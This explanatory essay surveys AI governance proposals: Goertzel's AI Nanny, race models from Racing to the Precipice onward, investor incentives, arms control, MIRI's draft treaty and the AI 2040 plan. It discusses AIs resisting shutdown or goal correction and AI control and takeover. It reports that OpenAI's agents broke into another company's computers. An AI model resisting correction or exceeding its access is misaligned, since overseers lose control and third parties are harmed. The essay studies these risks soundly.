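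Goertzel thought that setting goals should be manageable in a system with an explicit list of them, like the ones he was designing. He conceded that it might be much harder in a copy of the human brain, whose makers would only weakly understand how it worked. The most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which are not copies of brains, but their makers have a similarly limited understanding of how they work. This makes his fourth premise weaker now than when he wrote it.

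Chalmers objected in his reply that a nanny is surely harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because its builders must also provide the safeguards and the means of control. By the time they finish, someone else may have an ordinary AI one level higher, which would make the nanny obsolete. If a project is three years ahead of its rivals but the extra work takes five years, it finishes two years too late. Chalmers suggested that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might keep its lead, but he doubted that countries could coordinate so closely. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

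### Who would install it, and could anyone correct it?

Critics told Goertzel that the nanny would require a world government, and he more or less agreed. Either one party would have to impose the machine, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw the dangers. But governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world could perhaps also agree to stop dangerous research themselves. If so, the first premise would fail and they would have less need of a nanny.

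The nanny's builders might also hide a command in the code that makes it obey only them. Goertzel replied that this would be unwise, since others who suspected it would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password. That threat might deter the builders before the nanny is switched on, but once it is running it could protect them. His other suggestion, an open and international project that many people could inspect, is a better answer.

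A further worry is that nobody can state the nanny's goals exactly, and a machine with a strong inhibition against changing its goals would not let anyone fix an error in them. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. The nanny's duty to stay open-minded is meant to help, but he admitted that the nanny might misinterpret that duty as well. He wanted people to gain experience with the machine before giving it much power. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the machine had started, when nobody could undo the mistake.

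Goertzel was less convincing about Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and resist being turned off. Goertzel said the argument was mainly evolutionary and applied only to machines competing with others of similar power. But a nanny with no competitors would still have a reason to stay on, because it can't protect anyone when it is off. Goertzel was more convincing when he said, as Yudkowsky had, that power alone gives a machine no reason to abandon its goals. If handing over control really is one of those goals, a powerful nanny would still have a reason to do it.

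The hand-over is also flawed, because the goal requires the nanny to give control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years but does not require that AI to be safe. Goertzel chose 200 years somewhat arbitrarily, and said that if the hard problems were still unsolved by then, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up power. But by then, a nanny that followed its instructions literally would already have given control to a more intelligent AI. The 2012 paper also considered a nanny that would prevent the singularity permanently, which would remove the deadline but contradict the fifth premise.

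If researchers found a safe design after only 20 years, they might have to wait another 180. Goertzel did not mind, because people would live well and nobody would die against their will. When critics asked what would happen at the end, he said he had no idea, and that this was the reason for the delay.

### Using the first AI to stop the others

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, gave the nanny a place in a wider classification. Most work on AI safety is "local" in their terms, because it tries to make one AI safe and does nothing about the rest. A "global" solution has to cover every AI on Earth. They sorted global solutions mainly by how many AI systems would exist in the end:

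- **No AI.** Governments ban advanced AI, or something else prevents it.
- **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from creating another.
- **Many AIs.** A network of AIs polices its own members and stops any one of them from taking over.
- **Humans inside AI.** People enhance themselves or become part of the AI.

The nanny falls mostly under the "One AI" category. Turchin and colleagues described weaker versions of it. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving machines. Another is a large AI that an international project like CERN would build from neural networks and stored knowledge. A third is a police force of many narrow AIs. Turchin's group thought Goertzel's original would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence, but that a weaker system might be able to police research while people could still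 control it.

They also suggested that a nanny built from opaque neural networks would have trouble improving itself. This looks less reassuring in 2026, when neural networks help develop their successors even though nobody fully understands how these networks work. Opacity also makes the nanny's goals harder to check.

Their main criticism was that Goertzel had not explained how the nanny would gain power over the whole world. If an American AI had to stop a Chinese one, international law might treat this as an act of war. A rival that learned of the plan might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. They thought governments might accept a common nanny after a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries.

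A first AI could also intervene once and leave the rest to people. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", and his usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics chips, though he did not recommend exactly that. The AI would not have to govern anyone for two centuries, so its makers would have fewer goals to specify. It would still need enormous power, and other countries would have the same reasons to fear it.

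In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposed a computer copy of a human mind as the guardian, because he thought Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control. An upload would understand human wishes without anyone having to write them down. But when critics warned Goertzel that power corrupts, he had answered that this is a fact about human psychology and not about machines, and that answer would not apply to an upload, which would have human psychology.

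### Goertzel's turn to decentralised AI

Goertzel now favours decentralised development over an AI Nanny. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, he calls halting development "next to impossible by this point" and argues that AI will be safer if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. He fears that alarm about extinction will drive the work underground or give a small elite control over it. He leads SingularityNET, which develops a decentralised platform for AI. His team is building an AGI system called Hyperon because he does not think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can reach human-level intelligence on their own.

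The essay does not mention the nanny, and its advice conflicts with Goertzel's 2011 proposal for one system to watch everybody. By 2025 he wanted no one to control the most powerful systems. He had suggested building the nanny through an open, democratic process, but the finished machine would still have concentrated extraordinary power in one place.

By mid-2026 Goertzel had also argued for building AGI faster, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He expects human-level AI around 2029 and superintelligence within months of it, and thinks a beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can keep humanity from destroying itself. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he had not quite convinced himself of this.

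Goertzel still accepts some of the reasoning behind the nanny. He thinks nobody can stop the technology, and he warned Shapira that even an AI below human level could kill a large part of humanity if it gained control of military weapons. But his second premise, that small groups can do more and more damage, is hard to reconcile with giving everyone powerful AI. He compares decentralised AI to open-source software, which is often safer than software with secret code. But open-source programs become safer because many people find and fix faults after release, and that works only if people can survive the early faults.

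## Why rivals cut corners: the "Racing to the Precipice" model

Goertzel's later plan would let thousands of teams build AI, so its safety depends partly on how teams behave when each wants to finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem, in which teams race to create the first AI and can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as an eight-page technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016.

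### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build an AI without precautions. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team that trails by 0.2 can therefore tie the leader by lowering *s* by 0.2.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", the degree to which the team dislikes seeing a rival succeed. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left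 out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach one by each reducing their precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains by reducing them further.

### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *D* to the second team. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking pays only if

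s − D > s(1 − e), which means s > D/e.

The leader can therefore hold its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that kept its safety at 0.9 would lose, because the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.7, and staying behind would be worth only 0.45 to it. If the leader dropped to 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and would gain nothing by doing so because staying behind is already worth 0.2 to it.

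The leader can maintain a safety level of at most D/e. If the second team dropped all its precautions, the leader would have to lower its safety level to *D*, which is 0.2 in this example. The second team would only hurt itself by doing this, since it would still lose and a disaster would become more likely. If the teams are exactly equal, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

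The most capable team wins at every level of enmity, so cutting corners never changes who wins. If every team took full safety precautions, none would be worse off. The teams are in danger because none can count on the others to stay safe, which is the problem arms control agreements are meant to solve.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

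In one case no team knows any capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Since all the teams choose the same safety, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A tiny cut in safety, ε, raises that chance by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. The cut also adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

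se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

In another case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Its safety is then x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they probably won't win, so the extra risk they take is unlikely to hurt them.

The table applies the report's formulas to three settings. It gives the chance of disaster before anyone knows which capabilities the teams will have.

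| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| | 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| µ = 4, enmity 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. A team has most reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, and an ignorant team can't know either. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger of such knowledge an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true information.

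Letting teams learn their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can raise or lower the risk of disaster. When capabilities vary widely, a disaster under private information requires a weak winner, which happens only if every team is weak. Under public information, it requires only two strong teams with similar capabilities, which is much more common. When capability matters less and enmity is low, as in the middle setting, public information lowers the risk because a leader that can see its lead can take more precautions.

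Extra teams usually add to the danger. When teams' capabilities are public, the reason is that the average gap between first and second place is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. The exception is when capabilities are private and µ is high, because a larger field is then more likely to include a strong team that wins without taking risks.

These results depend on a few strong assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't watch a rival and respond later. Any information the teams have is accurate. Their capabilities are independent, although real companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. In the model, every precaution slows a team down. Some real precautions, such as testing that finds faults before customers do, also improve the product, so a team would take them even in a race.

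The report recommended favouring technical approaches that reward risk-taking less, merging teams, and reducing enmity through shared discoveries and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public case to study a windfall clause, a promise firms make in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2, and the winner shares enough with its rivals to lower the value of winning from 1 to 0.9 and raise the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.6. Overtaking a leader with safety level s is now worthwhile only if 0.9(s − 0.2) > 0.6s, which means s > 0.6. The leader can therefore hold its safety at 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

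### Investors who ignore the end of the world

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team counts a disaster as the worst possible outcome. The economist James Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that a company's investors might ignore that outcome entirely. He considered a firm trying to build an AGI, with three possible results: the firm fails and its investors lose money, it succeeds and they get rich, or the AI destroys the value of money, either by killing everyone or by making everything abundant. Miller called this last result "foom", a word he borrowed from Yudkowsky.

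An investor choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond can ignore the chance of foom, because foom would make both worthless. In one of Miller's examples, a safe research plan has a 50 per cent chance of riches and a 50 per cent chance of failure. A dangerous plan has a 1 per cent chance of each and a 98 per cent chance of foom. If foom doesn't happen, the shares beat the bond half the time under either plan, so a selfish investor finds the two plans equally attractive.

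A firm can even attract money by making its failures deadlier. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of riches and a 90 per cent chance of ordinary failure, so its shares beat the bond a tenth of the time. If it changes its plan so that the chance of ordinary failure falls to 10 per cent and the other 80 per cent becomes extinction, the shares beat the bond in half of the cases where investors survive.

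Miller also thought that investors could give a firm a reason to avoid Friendly AI. If its managers could choose between profits and a utopia without money, they would probably choose the utopia, and the investors would get no special reward for their risk. Nobody would believe the managers if they promised to choose profits. The firm could reassure investors by making its software incompatible with a friendly design, so that an intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe that its managers would also want to avoid.

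Miller gives a reason, absent from *Racing to the Precipice*, why competition makes this worse. A firm does not know how hard it is to keep an AI under control. If control is hard, some rival will probably destroy the world whatever the firm does, so the firm's choice matters mainly if control is fairly easy. Suppose that control is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that rivals cause a catastrophe with a probability of 90 per cent if it is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. If the world survives the rivals, there is then a 90 per cent chance that control is easy, and the firm should plan on that basis. It will therefore take more risks, as will any rivals that reason the same way.

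In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a 2013 interview, Muehlhauser asked why investors would not refuse to fund a dangerous project. Miller compared the project to a mine that holds a priceless metal and perhaps a monster that would end civilisation. He argued that if you don't fund the mine, someone else will, so you bear the danger either way and may as well share the profits. This argument holds for a small shareholder, whose money makes almost no difference to whether the project goes ahead. But a founder or a very large backer can change what the company does, and so has a reason to consider whether to refuse.

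Hanson replied similarly in a comment printed with the chapter. He thought private companies were more likely than public ones to attempt such a project. He noted that 83.2 per cent of private firms are run by a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider cases in which money loses its value. He also thought it extreme to assume that one firm would suddenly build the whole system, as he had argued in his debate with Yudkowsky. Miller conceded in the interview that his analysis is worthless to anyone who considers a sudden explosion unlikely enough.

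### When the race lasts longer than one move

Later theorists dropped the assumption that teams choose only once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams take many steps towards the goal and choose at each one whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also earn money along the way and share each round's market in proportion to their speed. If one of two firms ignores safety and works 1.5 times as fast as the other, it takes 60 per cent of that round's market, so it has a reason to cut corners even if it never wins the final prize.

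The 2019 model also assumes that only the unsafe team bears the risk, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster ruins everyone. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the kind of accident. A faulty product may bankrupt its maker and help its rivals, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm them all.

Researchers have turned games of this type into experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which companies race for at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always earns more in the current round. At the end, a random draw may wipe out everything a company has earned, with odds that depend on how often it chose the unsafe option. Frontier language models playing the companies in the study used more extreme strategies than people did.

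*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, and that those behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, and their own first moves tended to influence the rest of the race. This fits *Racing to the Precipice*, where a weak team has the least to lose and a clear lead allows more safety. However, the findings came from exploratory analyses, and volunteers in a game risk much less than companies or governments do.

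*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players, such as the United States and China, and assumes that safety takes time to develop. In a basic version, safety after *τ* years of work is 1 − exp(−λτ), where *λ* is the rate at which researchers learn. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, safety reaches 39 per cent after five years and 63 per cent after ten. A player that moves first to avoid losing gives up years of work that would have made its machine safer. The formula assumes that both players learn at the same rate however much they spend on safety, which the paper lists as a limitation.

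*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. At low levels of danger, the firms race for ever. At intermediate levels, they may either race or pace themselves. When pacing, firms that are level with each other pause slightly above the threshold and wait for safety research to catch up.

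Firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing even under the pacing strategy, presumably because the wait would be too long. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of racing beyond the threshold takes another six months of pause to undo, and two years takes another two years. Firms that want to slow down together therefore have a better chance if they start early.

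Faster safety research makes pacing more likely. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that each firm would still race if it expected the other to.

The result about information also changes when the race is repeated. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found in such a model with two firms that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is probably because a firm can pause safely only if it would soon notice a rival that kept going. If it notices after a month, the rival gains at most a month's lead, but after a year the race may be over. In the 2013 model, information was dangerous because a team could use it only to decide how far to cut its own precautions. In a repeated race, it can also use the information to check on its rivals.

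*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. So the 2013 finding that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous is better supported than the warning about too much information.

Secrecy has other drawbacks that the original model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can prevent teams from building the trust that would reduce enmity. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*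 (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The same paper notes that even people who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. Teams in the 2013 model know their own level of safety exactly, but real teams have to estimate it, and the one that underestimates the danger most is likely to go ahead first. If each of five careful teams has a 10 per cent chance of badly misjudging its machine, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will.

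### Does talking about a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way, because the language could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to help find descriptions that favour cooperation, though they accepted that the race language partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals.

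Under the formula D/e, talk could do harm in two ways. It could increase enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a rise in enmity from 0.25 to 1 takes the risk of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent, even if nobody's technology changes. Talk could also make the leader underestimate its lead. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.4 ahead can keep its safety at 0.4. If it believes it is only 0.05 ahead, it will cut its safety to 0.05, which raises the risk from 60 to 95 per cent. "Racing to the Precipice" compares ignorance with accurate knowledge, but mistaken beliefs may be more dangerous than either.

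Governments have made such mistakes. In the late 1950s, American experts were convinced that the United States was in a desperate race to catch up with the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" did not exist, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses the episode to argue for gathering intelligence about other states' real capabilities and intentions. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project had also believed they were racing Hitler to the atomic bomb, though Germany had given up any large-scale attempt in 1942.

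The US government has since adopted the language of a race. In July 2025 it published an AI plan titled "Winning the AI Race", with more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Some used it to oppose safety regulation. The article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. A company that wants fewer rules has a reason to say that a rival is close behind, whether or not this is true.

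Contributors to essays published in 2026 by Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project go further. They think the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The claim is hard to test, because a real race would produce the same talk. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives it some theoretical support. If racing and pacing are both equilibria, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and a leader who keeps announcing a race gives the rival good reason to expect one. Talk has less influence where the danger is so low that the firms would race anyway.

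Other critics question whether winning is worth as much as the racers suppose. An article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market, so coming second may not be so bad. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast benefits even a selfish competitor. She compares the situation to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Even in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with an enmity below 1 would rather lose to a careful rival than win with an AI that is almost certain to cause a disaster.

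## Arms control for an intelligence explosion

The usual remedy for a race like the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is a treaty with inspections. Four years before the model appeared, Carl Shulman asked whether such a treaty would work for AI.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) began with the familiar objection that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI down. Some who raised it cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman examined where that comparison fails. In a 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to make an AI treaty work.

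### How AI differs from the bomb

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States was four years ahead of the Soviet Union, and keeping its monopoly by force would have been very expensive and killed many people. In an intelligence explosion, a much shorter lead could matter more, because the leader's research speeds up before anyone else's does. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 20 times faster, and a rival reaches the same speed six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in ten years at the old pace.

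Shulman and Armstrong thought that a lead of many technological generations might let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A single new generation of weapons is unlikely to allow this. They were less worried about drones, because a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons. They also noted that the Soviet Union got its bomb sooner through espionage, and AI secrets may leak too. If they leak quickly, the lead shrinks, as Hanson expected.

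Developing AI is also dangerous in itself. The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, so there is little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe. The danger is harder to rule out with AI because good behaviour in early tests proves little, as Yudkowsky also argued. Everyone would share that risk, while the winner would get most of the benefits. Faster development also makes supervision harder. A project with more computing power can run its AIs faster or in more copies, but people can then no longer follow in detail what the AIs are doing.

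These dangers give states a strong reason to agree. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to countries that have their own nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. An AI project that could start an intelligence explosion threatens all countries, because it might cause an accident or let its owner dominate the rest.

Verification, which means checking that the parties keep an agreement, looked much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons in 2011. A nuclear bomb requires rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needed only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every country. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish.

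They thought early AI systems might help. If the first advanced systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. This is close to Goertzel's AI nanny. It can't make the first systems safe, because somebody has to win that part of the race before enforcement begins. The winner would also be imposing rules on the losers rather than negotiating a treaty with them as equals.

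### What inspectors can now count

The move to very large data centres weakened McGinnis's argument about work in a garage. It has also made verification easier since 2011, because inspectors can count the specialised chips inside them. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that few companies design or manufacture these chips. Designers include Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report an estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another.

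AI chips can serve the same role in an AI treaty as enriched uranium does in nuclear treaties. But the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so inspectors need to know how it is being used as well as where it is. In a Lawfare podcast, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo suggested limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Training spreads one huge calculation over many chips that must constantly exchange results. With slow connections, a data centre could still serve customers but would be extremely inefficient for training.

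Other methods need monitoring devices that engineers have not finished. Alexander expects them to take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1 to 1 per cent. These costs are small for the industry, so the delay may matter more. The American think tank IFP recommends speeding up the work now.

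### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable before it can automate AI research. The halt could last for decades, and people could keep using today's AI systems.

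The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join, and expect the United States and China to have enough influence to bring in nearly all of them.

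**Limits on training.** The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The table gives the draft's two thresholds and how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each if every chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

| Size of the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
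| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and a threshold that is too high could be disastrous.

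**Control of chips.** Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, even though this would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also don't want to rely on voluntary declarations, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

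The restrictions on research are the most controversial clause. Better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only about 1.2 × 10²². The 16 unmonitored chips could then finish it in nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

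The draft would therefore forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the training runs they approve for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research. But researchers could test many new ideas in runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval. The clause would probably slow research considerably without stopping it.

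**Enforcement.** Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that kept working towards superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Members could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which seems to allow sabotage and perhaps military force.

The restrictions would end once the danger had passed. One condition for lifting them might be that researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Another might be a single development project that the whole world monitors.

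Scher and colleagues concede that a country could break out of their treaty quickly, because the chips would still exist. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could use existing AI, and because they expect strong verification to be enough.

They also concede that governments could abuse powers to monitor computers and researchers. They reply that superintelligence, on the present course, could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison favours the treaty if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

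Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 his team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a recommendation, in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments follow their own interests. In this scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

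The plan is built on four principles.

To buy time for alignment research, the United States and China would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would work on alignment in guarded data centres, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries. Such monitoring is a smaller task than policing a treaty, which Shulman and Armstrong had imagined early AIs might do. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

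**Open research.** New training would take place in data centres with inspectors from several countries, and companies would publish their methods, though conversations with customers would stay private. Outside scientists could then judge whether a method was safe, so nobody would have to trust a single regulator. It would also be harder for a company to give its AI a hidden loyalty to the company's owners. Because competitors could copy every improvement, companies would have less commercial reason to race.

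**Broad diffusion.** The team wants companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders, so that no company or president controls all the most capable systems. They expect this to follow largely from the first two principles.

If a deal to slow AI development collapsed after several years, the countries would race again with far more computing power, because chip factories would have kept working during the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a transition to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take five weeks.

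The team proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" (compute is the computing power used to train and run AI). Both governments would have switches to disable the data centres built after the deal. In case the switches failed, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend computers so close to the other. If war threatened, each would expect to lose them and would destroy them first.

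Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains when this safeguard matters most. If an ordinary race is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause the explosion that the deal was meant to avoid. The safeguard would have to work during a crisis, when each government has most reason to keep its chips running. It would also be expensive to use, since much of both economies would by then depend on those data centres.

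### The authors' own odds

Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do, and has compared this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

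A co-author gives more detailed guesses in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. He puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. He puts it at 50 per cent for a cruder slowdown that limits computing power without exempting safety research, and at 20 per cent for no slowdown. By these guesses, the quality of a slowdown matters more than whether there is one. He even thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do harm, by using up political support or letting competitors catch up.

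Such estimates are opinions, and they change with events. When Kokotajlo recorded an episode of the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, the host said Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A had risen from 15 to 18 per cent after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. His estimate for an unrestrained race had fallen from 30 to 20 per cent.

Kokotajlo also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He took seriously a complaint by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the plan reinforces the story of a race with China. His team had used that story because policymakers already believed it.

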